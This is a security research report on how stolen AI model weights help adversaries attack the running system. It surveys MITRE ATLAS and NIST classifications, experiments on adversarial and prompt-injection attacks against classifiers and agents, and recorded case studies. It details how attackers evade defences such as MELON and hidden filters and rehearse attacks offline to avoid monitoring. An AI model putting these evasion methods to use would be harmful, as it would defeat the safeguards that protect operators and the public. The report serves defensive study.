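MITRE recommends encrypting models (AML.M0012) and links that advice to artifact collection and intellectual property theft but, surprisingly, not to full access or exfiltration. A thief who copies only a stored, encrypted model and lacks the key has no usable weights. However, the server must decrypt the model to run it, so an intruder with enough control of the server could copy it then.

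MITRE links six mitigations to White-Box Optimization, including the two for full access. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what each mitigation could do after a theft. ATLAS doesn't provide this assessment.

| Mitigation | Linked to full access? | Possible use once an adversary has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access control for stored models (M0005) | Yes | Protects a replacement model, but not the one already copied |
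| Distribution methods (M0017) | Yes | Limits further copies |
| Model hardening (M0003) | No | Makes harmful inputs harder to find, if the stolen model was already hardened or the developer retrains it |
| Model ensembles (M0006) | No | Requires an input to fool models that the adversary may not have |
| Input restoration (M0010) | No | Changes each input before it reaches the model, which may undo the adversary's work |
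| Input detection (M0015) | No | Blocks inputs that look manipulated |

Ensembles combine the outputs of several models. MITRE advises using models that differ in architecture, training or features, so that an input that fools one of them can't decide the result. After a theft, the agency could add models that the thief has never seen. It would have to do this if all the original models were in the same folder on the contractor's server, because the thief probably took all of them and can prepare an input that fools the whole group. The same input might also fool the new models.

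Input restoration includes compressing or resampling an image, removing noise, and applying random transformations. MITRE lists it for deployment and maintenance as well as earlier stages, so an agency could add it after someone steals the weights, without retraining the model. Fresh random transformations resemble the replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep, because the thief can't know in advance which transformation the system will apply. The thief can still look for inputs that fool the model after most transformations, so MITRE recommends testing restoration against adversaries who take it into account.

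The descriptions of ensembles and input detection don't include that recommendation, though it is just as relevant there. Input detection can examine each input with statistical tests or a second model, or look for suspicious patterns across many queries. A thief who does the searching offline leaves no such pattern, so only examining single inputs would help, and even that could fail if the thief also stole the detector.

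All four mitigations that could act after a theft have names beginning with "Predictive AI". For jailbreaks of language models, MITRE instead recommends guardrails, guidelines and alignment. Guardrails are filters and permission checks around the model, while guidelines are instructions such as the system prompt. An agency can replace either after a theft without training anything, which makes them the nearest thing a language model has to a new cipher key. The comparison is limited because an attacker can still use the stolen copy to see how the model responds to almost any prompt, and may be able to extract the new system prompt. Alignment is training that shapes the model's behaviour, and its effects are in the stolen weights.

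For agencies that test their systems, the most important gap concerns AML.M0035, a mitigation in which an organisation stages controlled attacks on itself and fixes what it finds. MITRE links this mitigation to dozens of techniques, including jailbreaks, evasion and the extraction of a model through queries, but not to full access, exfiltration by cyber means, white-box optimisation or offline verification. ATLAS doesn't discourage testers from using the weights in an evasion exercise. But an agency that built its test plan from these links would have a reason to simulate an attacker copying the model's behaviour through its API, but not one who already has the weights.

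For recovery, MITRE also recommends that where an adversary may have tampered with a model, the organisation test whether it can detect the change and restore a trusted version. Restoring that version removes the tampering, but it doesn't help after a thief has copied the model, because the thief still has the same trusted version. The two ATLAS mitigations linked to full access include no equivalent procedure for this kind of theft.

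ATLAS explains clearly that a stolen model can help someone attack the original, but it offers almost no guidance on what to do after the theft. MITRE has a reasonable defence, since ATLAS mainly catalogues what adversaries do and was never meant to be an incident-response manual. Its links between techniques and mitigations are also suggestions, so agencies can use mitigations it doesn't list. Agencies have other guidance on responding to breaches, but general guidance is unlikely to explain how a stolen model can be used against the original.

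### Five attackers under both schemes

The table below classifies five attackers who target the export-licence model, on the assumption that the agency took a public language model and trained it further on its own data. The NIST columns use the 2025 definitions. NIST released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and still includes attackers' knowledge in its classification. It is open for comment until 18 December.

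| Attacker | NIST general definition (2.1.4) | NIST white-box evasion (2.2.1) | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| API user who knows nothing else | Black-box | Not white-box | Inference API Access (T0040) |
| Holder of the public base model | Gray-box, if the attacker knows that the agency built on it | Not white-box | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (T0002.001), then Use Pre-Trained Model as a proxy (T0005.002) |
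| Thief with the weights only | Gray-box | White-box, if the attacker also knows the architecture | Full AI Model Access (T0044), if the attacker also knows the architecture and output categories |
| Thief with the weights, prompt and filters | Gray-box | White-box, on the same condition | Full AI Model Access, plus Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056) |
| Insider with everything, including the training data | White-box | White-box | Full AI Model Access, plus whatever else the insider collects or changes |

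Under NIST's general definition, the holder of the public base model and both thieves are all gray-box attackers, although only the thieves can practise attacks on the agency's actual model. ATLAS and the narrower NIST definition put the thieves in a separate category, so either would be more useful to the agency here.

If the agency had used the public model without further training, the second row would change. Anyone who downloaded the model would have the same weights as the agency without stealing anything. They would have full access in the ATLAS sense and be white-box attackers under the narrower NIST definition. MITRE recognises that adversaries can craft attacks directly when public files include parts of the model in production. Neither of the mitigations linked to full access would help. The agency would have to assume from the first day that attackers had the weights, and rely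 on its prompt, filters and staff.

The "weights only" row depends on what the stolen file contains. MITRE notes that pre-trained models can define the architecture as well as the parameters, and that architectures may also be stored in separate configuration files. A thief whose file contains only parameters would still have to identify the public model that the agency started from.

ATLAS doesn't distinguish well between the two thieves and the insider, since all three have Full AI Model Access. Only the other techniques they use can tell them apart. Taking the system prompt from a configuration file counts as Extract LLM System Prompt. Access to a filter that is itself an AI model would count as a second case of Full AI Model Access. A list of banned words isn't a model, so Full AI Model Access doesn't cover a filter of that kind, although knowing the list could be just as useful to the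 front company.

The insider also has the training data and so counts as a white-box attacker under NIST's general definition. The insider may be able to alter the agency's own copy of the model, which ATLAS treats as a separate technique, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018).

An agency could avoid most of these problems by listing techniques and components together instead of choosing one label. For example, it might record that the foreign service collects and exfiltrates the model (AML.T0035, AML.T0025), has full access to a copy (AML.T0044), tests attacks offline (AML.T0042), and reaches the live system through the public web form (AML.T0047), but does not have the prompt, the filters or the training data. A tester with that description would know which files to ask for.

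## Experiments on what knowing the weights adds to an attack

MITRE describes attacks optimised on a model's own weights as the most effective against that model. A hypothetical detector shows why. It multiplies each of a file's 1,000 features by a weight, adds the results and blocks any file that scores above 0.5. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker has a file that scores 0.65 and can change each feature by at most 0.02.

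An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 1,000 changes reduce it by 0.2. The file now scores 0.45 and gets through. The attacker needs one calculation and no queries.

Without the weights, the attacker can submit the original file and then change one feature at a time to see whether the score rises or falls. This takes 1,001 queries, and the defender can log all of them. Testing several features at once would take fewer queries. Guessing the direction of each change would typically move the score by only about 0.006, because the changes would mostly cancel out.

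The attacker could also train a replica on similar data. Suppose the replica's weights have the correct sign for 750 of the 1,000 features. The 250 wrong changes cancel out 250 of the right ones, so the score falls by only 0.1, to 0.55, and the detector still blocks the file. To get the file through, the attacker would have to make each change 1.5 times as large.

An attacker who knows the weights can therefore make smaller changes and send fewer queries. Smaller changes matter little to the front company, which can rewrite its application freely, but sending fewer queries helps anyone who wants to avoid notice.

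### Image and malware classifiers

The Fast Gradient Sign Method makes a similar calculation for a neural network. Vassilev and colleagues give a figure of under 1,000 queries for black-box attacks. Testing one feature at a time would take far more, since a standard test image has about 150,000 pixel values.

However, many of the models in such experiments were easy targets. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked two versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. Three of the newest black-box attacks succeeded 81 to 90 per cent of the time on the ordinary version, so knowing the weights could not have added much. No black-box attack reached 17 per cent on the adversarially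 trained version.

The table gives the attacks' success rates on three hardened models. AutoAttack is a standard white-box test, and Square was the most successful query-based attack. The researchers prepared the transfer attacks on ordinary image classifiers.

| Hardened target | White-box (AutoAttack) | Queries (Square) | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a small model | 50.5% | 20.6% | 0.9–2.3% |
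| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 1.0–2.9% |
| Swin-L, a large model with stronger defences | 26.0% | 8.7% | 0.2–1.1% |

On the hardened ResNet-50, the white-box attack succeeded almost three times as often as the best query attack and 15 times as often as the best transfer attack. Knowing the weights helped the attacker most when the developers had hardened the model.

Some of this gap came from choosing a poor stand-in model. When Djilani and colleagues prepared one transfer attack on a hardened model instead of an ordinary one, its success against Swin-L rose from 0.5 to 8.2 per cent. Hardened stand-ins did worse against ordinary targets than ordinary ones did. An attacker without the weights therefore gains from knowing how the developers trained the target, which is partial knowledge that NIST calls gray-box.

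*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between having the exact weights and having a close copy. The target was Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify each attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for something else, the wrong scanner might let it through. Gmail ran the same weights that Google had published, so anyone could prepare an attack on the model directly.

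Using those weights, the researchers fooled Magika about 90 per cent of the time by changing 10 bytes of a file. They then trained a copy with the same architecture and similar data but a different random starting point. Ten-byte changes prepared on this copy fooled the original only 35 per cent of the time. But they could train more copies and look for changes that fooled all of them at once. With enough copies, the results approached those of the white-box attack.

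This attacker did not need the exact weights because the architecture and training code were public and similar files were easy to collect. Someone attacking the export-licence model would probably find it harder to train good copies to replace the stolen weights, because past licence applications are not public.

Practising on a stand-in can also greatly reduce the number of queries. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an attack on Android malware detectors in which the only feedback from the detector is whether it accepts or rejects a file. When the stand-in had the same architecture and features as the target but different training data, the attack succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time, with an average of 3.6 queries per file. Across all the Android settings, it succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time, with an average of 7.4 queries. A defender who watched for hundreds of similar queries would probably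 miss this attack.

A large gap between white-box and black-box results may come much more from differences in the attackers' tasks than from differences in their knowledge. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows malware detector. Their white-box attack succeeded every time and their black-box attack 13 per cent of the time. But the white-box attacker altered the numbers that the detector computes from a program, without having to produce a program that matched them. The black-box attacker had to produce real programs that still ran, which is much harder.

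Li and colleagues also found that training the detector to resist one of these attacks gave no protection against the other. Image classifiers hardened against white-box attacks, by contrast, also resisted black-box ones. The results probably differ because the image attacks all made small adjustments to pixel values, while the malware attacks made different kinds of changes. An agency whose model passes a white-box test should therefore check which changes the tester tried before assuming that weaker attackers will fail too.

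### Attacks that take the defences into account

Developers have often tested their defences against attackers who didn't try to get around them. Vassilev and colleagues describe how two researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. Other researchers defeated defences that hide the gradient. They approximated the part of the calculation that the defence had made unusable, and then attacked as before.

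Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found much the same with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including protective prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

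Tests of MELON, a defence for AI agents that read untrusted documents, give a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing about a defence when access to the model stays the same. MELON runs the model once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from a document rather than the user. An automated search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When the search used full knowledge of how MELON works, it found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

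The extra 19 percentage points came entirely from knowing about the defence. An agency with a similar safeguard would also have reason to protect the design documents, which a contractor might well keep on the same server as the model.

People did even better than the automated search, also without access to the weights. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which defences they faced, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. In each of 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

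This comparison favours the people, because it counts a scenario as a success if any participant managed it, while the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' combined result is still striking, given that they could see only what the agent did.

### Gradients and search on language models

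In the same set of experiments, Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, a protective prompt called RPO. The gradient attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. An attack based on reinforcement learning, in which a second language model learns from its failures, succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Both rates were so close to 100 per cent that the test couldn't show much difference between the methods. The reinforcement-learning attack was also not purely black-box, because its scoring used the probabilities that the target assigned to particular harmful text, which many public interfaces don't reveal.

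*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) made a fuller comparison. It tested agents in simulated offices, banks and travel services. The attacker hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, and succeeded if the agent carried them out. The main target was Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights.

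The white-box attacker used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to replace. The Gmail researchers had adapted this method to files. The black-box attacker used Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model writes possible instructions, another scores the agent's response, and the search continues from the most promising attempts. The table gives success rates on Qwen3-4B. A "universal" attack has to work across many tasks without the attacker knowing which one the user will request.

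| Attack | Gradients, with the weights | Search, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | Search, with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for one task | 23.0% | 44.6% | 36.6% |
| Universal | 24.1% | 45.2% | 10.7% |

The black-box search succeeded almost twice as often as the gradient attack when GPT-5 wrote the attacks. It was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single task compared with 1.5. But the universal search did much worse than the gradient attack when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks. The quality of the model writing the attacks could therefore matter more than access to the target's weights. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5, so black-box attackers may now do better.

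Hofer and colleagues then replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, and the attack worked about as well. In tests on two of the four simulated settings, it succeeded roughly 33 per cent of the time with random suggestions and 25 per cent with gradients. Gradients may be a poor guide here because replacing a word is not a small change. The Gmail attack was easier because it only had to change the file type that Magika reported. For an attack on an agent to succeed, the agent has to interpret the hidden instruction correctly and then use the right tool with the right details.

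The random version still compared its candidates by how likely the target model was to give the desired reply with each one. An attacker with the weights can calculate that likelihood exactly, while an attacker who sees only text cannot. So the experiment suggests that gradients were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the weights were useless.

Other researchers still consider gradients important. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) describes black-box jailbreaks as less effective because they lack gradient information, and suggests that companies may prefer white-box attacks for strict security tests. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which covers attacks on hate-speech detectors, offers some evidence that gradients help. The attackers trained imitations of each detector and used them to prepare their text. In the best case, using the imitation's gradients raised the success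 rate against the real detector from 51 to 64 per cent and reduced the number of queries. Results for another type of imitation were more mixed.

The results differ partly because the experiments used different tasks. A hate-speech detector gives a single score, like the invented detector with 1,000 features, which makes it a simple target for gradient-based attacks. The export-licence model resembles such a detector if it only marks applications "flag" or "pass". Gradients might therefore help the foreign service more than the results for agents suggest.

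Comparisons between open and closed models don't settle how much knowing the weights adds to an attack. In *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on prompts, the same black-box attacks succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time on models with public weights and 26.5 per cent of the time on closed ones. These attacks don't use the weights, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

The weights also seem to add little to some privacy attacks. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports that earlier research found membership inference only marginally stronger on open-weight models than on closed ones. These attacks are generally weak against large general-purpose models but stronger against fine-tuned ones. The risk is therefore greater for an agency that has fine-tuned a public model on its own application records, which are the records an attacker would most want to identify.

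### Practising offline

Someone who steals a copy of the model can run any black-box search on it, as well as gradient-based attacks, without the agency seeing it. The results for agents are therefore better evidence of which method a thief should choose than of whether the theft is worthwhile.

Knowing the weights can make an attack much harder to notice. In the experiments with agents, the gradient attack ran for 800 steps and tried 256 candidates at each step, or 204,800 in all. An attacker with a private copy of the model needs only computing time to test that many candidates, but could not submit them all to a licensing office as odd applications without being noticed.

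Search needs far fewer attempts. When Nasr and colleagues tested language-model defences, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on judging whether one statement followed from another, and reduced its accuracy to 2 per cent within 20 queries. Their attacker first learned from the target's responses, so the total number of queries may have been higher.

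Even a few dozen attempts could expose an attacker who has to make them on the real system. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each odd application, independently of the others. The chance that they notice at least one of 40 is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. If the foreign service rehearses on its stolen copy and submits one application, the chance is 5 per cent. An attacker without the weights could reduce the risk by spreading attempts across several front companies, but each company would take time and money to set up.

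Practising privately also lets an attacker fail more often. Against GPT-5, the best attack that Hofer and colleagues tried, a universal one, succeeded in only about 5 per cent of trials. They ran the search for it four times, and at least one of the four resulting attacks succeeded for 30 per cent of the combinations of user's task and attacker's goal. Someone with a private copy can repeat the search many more times and submit only an attack that has worked reliably.

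An attacker can also develop an attack offline on a public model and hope that it works on the target. How well this works depends heavily on the type of attack. Hofer and colleagues took gradient attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded 22 to 36 per cent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

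Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer between models better. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), conversations that worked on one open model also worked at high rates on closed models from other developers. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for injections that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, which was less resistant. An attacker can therefore do well by practising on the most resistant model available.

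But transfer attacks succeed too inconsistently for an attacker to rely on them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Attacks that had fooled Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded between 12 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on the target. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks in general are not guaranteed to succeed. An attacker who has stolen the target's exact weights can develop attacks on that same model, so differences between models don't matter.

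If the agency trained its model from a public one, the results for the Qwen family suggest that attackers could get some of the benefit of knowing the model's weights by using the public version. However, the experiment compared models of different sizes. It did not compare a public model with a version that an agency had trained further.

### Prompts, filters and monitoring

Most of these experiments give the attacker more information about the rest of the system than the export-licence thief has. Hofer and colleagues assumed that both their attackers knew the agent's prompt templates and the tools it could use, which they described as following Kerckhoffs's principle. This is a sensible way to test an agent, but it means the experiment can't show how often an attack prepared on the weights alone would fail because the real prompt was different.

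The attacker also had generous access in the tests of filters. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters for language models, their search used each filter's confidence score and whether the filter had raised an alarm. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three filters and 71 per cent against the fourth. The agency's web form would presumably not report a confidence score. A thief who had copied the filter as well as the model could calculate the score, but one who had only the model would have to guess it.

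Ordinary rules can hinder an attack on a model, as they did in Gmail. Besides running Magika, Gmail checked each file's extension. It blocked ".exe" files immediately and appeared to send ".pdf" files straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of what Magika would have reported. To get a malicious PDF through, the researchers had to remove its extension. They also chose a file that popular antivirus programs already missed and altered it to deceive older file-type checks. The file reached a second account they controlled, but a recipient might have trouble opening it without its usual extension.

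Researchers usually counted these attacks as successful when an automatic check found a wrong label, a harmful answer or an unauthorised action. None of the attacks had to get past an official who reads applications, compares them with a company's earlier ones or telephones to ask about the goods, so the success rates are a poor estimate of how often a front company would obtain a licence.

A small change outside the published model did make a large difference at Gmail. Google scrambled the input with a secret key and one round of a standard encryption method, and retrained the model to work on the scrambled input. To test this defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 copies with other keys and prepared attacks that fooled all of them. Even when they changed 50 bytes, the attacks fooled the protected model only about 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per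 file.

The attackers in that test had neither the new weights nor the key, and the researchers acknowledge that someone with full access to the system could still succeed. They didn't report a test of whether the key still protects the model when an attacker steals only the weights.

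## Recorded incidents and exercises involving copied models

Researchers can give the attacker the weights in an experiment, so their results don't show how often attackers obtain weights or what they do next. The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS includes 68 case studies of attacks on AI systems. Only one describes a team that copied an organisation's private model, prepared an attack on the copy and used it against the running system. That team worked for the company it attacked, and ATLAS has no case study of a real adversary doing the same.

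### How MITRE grades its evidence

MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Most incidents were attacks by real adversaries, while in exercises researchers or red teams looked for weaknesses. About a quarter of the case studies are incidents.

The distinction between incidents and exercises isn't always clear. In 2020 an outside security researcher registered an account on a misconfigured server and reached the private code of Clearview AI, whose face-recognition tool police forces use. MITRE calls this an incident even though a researcher did it.

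Techniques also have a separate maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025 and defined as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". A Feasible technique has worked in research. A Demonstrated one has worked in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration. A technique is Realized if a real adversary has used it in an incident.

By these definitions Full AI Model Access is Demonstrated, because all four case studies that use it are exercises. Exfiltration via Cyber Means and AI Intellectual Property Theft are Realized. An agency could easily conclude from this that adversaries are known to have stolen weights, but the incidents behind the two labels concern other things:

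- In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package that posed as part of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. It sent out login keys, system settings and the first 1,000 files in each user's home directory. Some of those files may have been models, but MITRE doesn't report any.
- In 2025, the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware called LAMEHUG to collect files from computers in Ukraine's security and defence sector. The malware searched the Documents, Desktop and Downloads folders.
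- In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had trained their own models on the answers of its model Claude. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million queries. This was extraction through the public interface, and nobody copied a weights file.

MITRE (2026) has since added a maturity filter to the ATLAS website that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. An agency that filtered for Realized techniques would still see exfiltration but not full access, which is what a thief gains by stealing the model. The maturity label is based on published evidence, so a technique that victims rarely detect will tend to keep a low label even if adversaries use it often.

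### The Azure exercise

In 2020, Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The team gathered information about the target model, then entered the network with a valid account. It found and copied out the model file and the training data it needed, then used them offline to craft inputs that would make the model produce wrong outputs.

The team then reached the running model through an exposed API. It submitted the inputs once to check that they worked in production, then submitted them again to carry out the attack. MITRE reports that the team achieved its goals. Any monitoring the service had evidently didn't lead anyone to block the inputs between the trial and the attack.

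This is very close to what the foreign service does in the export-licence case, and it is the best evidence in ATLAS that the whole sequence can work outside a laboratory. But MITRE describes it in only eight short steps and doesn't cite a longer report. It doesn't say how many inputs there were, how often they succeeded, how long the team needed or whether Microsoft's defenders noticed the missing file.

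The exercise also can't show how much the weights contributed, because the team had the training data too and could have used it to train a good replica without opening the model file. A thief who took only the weights would not have had that data.

MITRE links the Azure exercise to collecting the model file, exfiltrating it and White-Box Optimization, but not to Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), even though the team had the whole model. An agency that read every case study listed under AML.T0044 would therefore miss the most relevant one.

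### Exposed registries and other copied models

The largest collection of copied models in ATLAS came from a study by the security company Trend Micro, which MITRE dates to September 2023. Using public search tools, the researchers found more than 8,000 container registries that were open to the internet because of mistakes such as missing passwords or badly set permissions. A container registry is an online store of container images, each of which packages a program with the files it needs to run, and organisations usually mean their registries to be private.

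They downloaded over 20,000 images, several terabytes in all, without having to log in. The images contained 1,453 different AI models, about half of them in ONNX, a common file format. The models did jobs such as recognising faces, identity documents and objects, and processing text. About 70 per cent of the registries also let outsiders upload files. An adversary could therefore have altered a model and put it back under the same name, and the owner's systems might have installed it automatically.

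In ATLAS, MITRE classes the case study as an exercise and describes the tampering only as something an adversary could do. Trend Micro makes a stronger claim, describing the case study as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". The researchers showed that they could get the models, but they didn't use the copies to craft inputs or try those inputs on anyone's running system.

The study still matters to an agency whose contractor keeps a model in a registry. An intruder who downloads the whole image may get the input-preparation code, settings and filters as well as the weights, and could then rehearse attacks on much more of the agency's system than someone who copied only a weights file. If the contractor doesn't record downloads, nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether anyone took the model.

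The table covers every case study that MITRE links to Full AI Model Access or White-Box Optimization. All six are exercises.

| Case study | How the team got a model | What the team did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure service (CS0010) | Copied the file from the company's network | Prepared inputs offline and used them on the running service |
| Face identification service (CS0012) | Trained a proxy on public data | Printed a pattern that made the real service misidentify people |
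| Android apps (CS0013) | Extracted models from apps on Google Play | Added a hidden trigger to the copies |
| Fake Hugging Face organisations (CS0027) | Received private models that employees uploaded by mistake | Showed how to hide malware in a model |
| Container registries (CS0028) | Downloaded images from open registries | Described how an adversary could alter the models |
| Google Photos (CS0058) | Recovered models from the Android app | Described attacks that the copies could make possible |

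In the face identification exercise, MITRE's red team attacked a commercial service without access to the model's weights. The team used the service's API to find out which people the model could identify, then trained a proxy model on public data. It optimised a visual pattern on the proxy to keep working despite changes such as a different angle or distance, then printed the pattern and placed it in front of the camera. MITRE tags this as White-Box Optimization, but its own definitions would make it a black-box transfer, so the exercise is evidence that an attacker can succeed without the weights.

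Researchers found 54 vulnerable Android apps, including apps for banknote recognition, face authentication and parental control. They inserted a small network that detects a chosen visual signal and then overrides the model's answer. The signal has no effect on the original app, so a victim would have to install the altered version. For an agency, this is a supply-chain problem, and keeping its own weights secret would not solve it if the attacker could build a replacement from a public model.

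In one exercise, a researcher registered accounts on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in the names of real companies. Employees assumed the accounts were official, asked to join and uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and replace. The researcher did not have to break into the companies' networks, and the employees had no reason to report a theft.

The Google Photos exercise, dated March 2025, shows the limits of encryption on a device that the attacker controls. Researchers at the company Skyld found some of the app's models stored without encryption. Others were encrypted, so the researchers captured them when the app decrypted them. This gave the researchers exact copies of models that Google was using, but MITRE mentions attacks on those models only as a possibility.

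### What real attackers did instead

ATLAS does include incidents in which people fooled an AI model with methods that took much less effort. The best documented involves the commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Phishing sites imitate a trusted company's page to collect passwords, and one part of the detector compares each page's appearance with those of known brands. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) found the 100 adversarial examples by searching only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain.

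According to a count that MITRE reproduces, the attackers changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred the logo 23 times and cropped it 20 times. Less often, they stretched the logo, left it out or put a pattern behind it. The counts add up to 147, so some pages must have combined several tricks. The tricks fooled the model that compares appearances, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

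The study can't rule out that attackers use gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector marked as uncertain. An attacker with the detector's weights could keep adjusting a page until the detector was confident that it was harmless, and the researchers would never see that page.

Two incidents involved government services. In Shanghai, two people bought photographs and personal details on the black market and used software to turn the photographs into moving faces. They fed these to the tax office's face-recognition check through a modified phone, then used the accounts to issue invoices from a fake company, collecting $77 million. In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. For each selfie, he wore the wig shown in the photo on the matching forged driving licence. He received at least $3.4 million before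 investigators caught him.

Neither scheme required knowledge of the model's weights. A fraudster who can succeed with a wig has no reason to break into a contractor's network first. This is probably the strongest reason to believe that attacks using stolen weights are rare, at least among attackers who want money.

It applies less well to the export-licence case. The frauds in Shanghai and California left missing money to trace, but a wrongly approved licence looks like any other file in the agency's records, and the goods may be abroad before anyone has a reason to reread it. A foreign intelligence service also has more skilled staff than a lone fraudster and more to lose if officials notice a series of failed attempts.

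Criminals have also stolen access to models without taking the weights. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who found cloud passwords on victims' systems and set up a service that could sell access to the victims' language models. This could cost a victim up to about $46,000 a day. To help avoid detection, the attackers checked whether each victim was recording prompts, which they wouldn't have to do with a private copy of the model.

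Researchers have attacked commercial products by training their own copies of the products' models. In 2019, a team noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in email headers. The team sent many emails through the filter, trained an imitation on the scores and used it to learn which words improved an email's score. Emails written with this knowledge got past the real filter. The scores gave the team much of the information it would have sought in the model's weights, and an agency that shows applicants its model's scores would expose its model in the same way.

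### Why there may be no recorded case

The records contain no real case, perhaps because adversaries seldom attack this way or because victims seldom find out. Some features of the records make the second explanation more likely.

Anthropic could detect the extraction of Claude because all 16 million queries passed through its service. A thief who works offline on a copied file sends no such queries. The D3FEND catalogue matches attacks to defences through the files, network traffic and other things an attack touches. Its entry for MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* lists none of these and includes a request for contributions.

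Intruders can also stay inside a network for several months, as one did in an espionage case that Microsoft's incident-response team investigated. MITRE doesn't mention stolen models in that case, but an intruder would have ample time to find a model.

Attacks on clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, come closest to a real theft of weights. By default, the clusters' control panels could be open to the internet, and anyone who reached one could run programs without a password. Researchers found several organisations' production workloads on the clusters, along with cryptocurrency miners on some and signs that outsiders had taken remote control. MITRE says adversaries could have collected production models but doesn't report whether they did. Copying a file changes nothing on the machine, so it is harder to notice than mining, which uses a lot of computing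 power.

The ATLAS case studies are also a poor sample of the attacks that occur. ATLAS depends partly on people choosing to submit cases, and Trend Micro wrote that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Security companies gain publicity from a published exercise, but an agency that has lost a model gains little from announcing it, and secrecy rules may forbid it from doing so. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025. Of the 35 added since then, only the Google Photos exercise involves full access. Many of the others concern AI agents, which are a newer and more visible target.

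A rough calculation shows how much the absence of cases can tell an agency. Suppose the victim has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the theft and a 20 per cent chance of noticing the later attack. If it notices both, suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of connecting them, and then a 20 per cent chance of publishing an account. The chance that any one attack becomes a public case is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006

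or 0.6 per cent. If adversaries had carried out 100 such attacks, independently of each other, the chance of there being no public case would be

(1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

With 1,000 attacks, the probability of seeing no cases would fall to about 0.002. The percentages are invented, and if detection is more likely than assumed here, the absence of cases is stronger evidence that attacks are rare. On these figures, an agency could reasonably conclude that such attacks are not happening in the thousands. It could not rule out several dozen, and a single attack would be enough for a foreign intelligence service interested in one country's export controls.

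## What government security advice says about an adversary who has the weights

An agency that can't rule out a secret theft of its model would probably look to its government's security advice for help. Such advice is mostly voluntary, and it shows what security agencies recommend, not what other agencies do. Five questions help to show how far each document prepares its readers for a thief who has the weights:

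1. Do the authors use NIST's knowledge levels, or cite NIST or ATLAS for them?
2. Do they name the weights as something to protect?
3. Do they say that stolen weights help someone attack the running system?
4. Do they ask for tests that assume the attacker has the weights?
5. Do they explain what to do once someone has taken the weights?

The last three questions matter most here because an agency could follow excellent advice on guarding its weights and still have no plan for what to do if an adversary gets them.

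### Where the advice comes from

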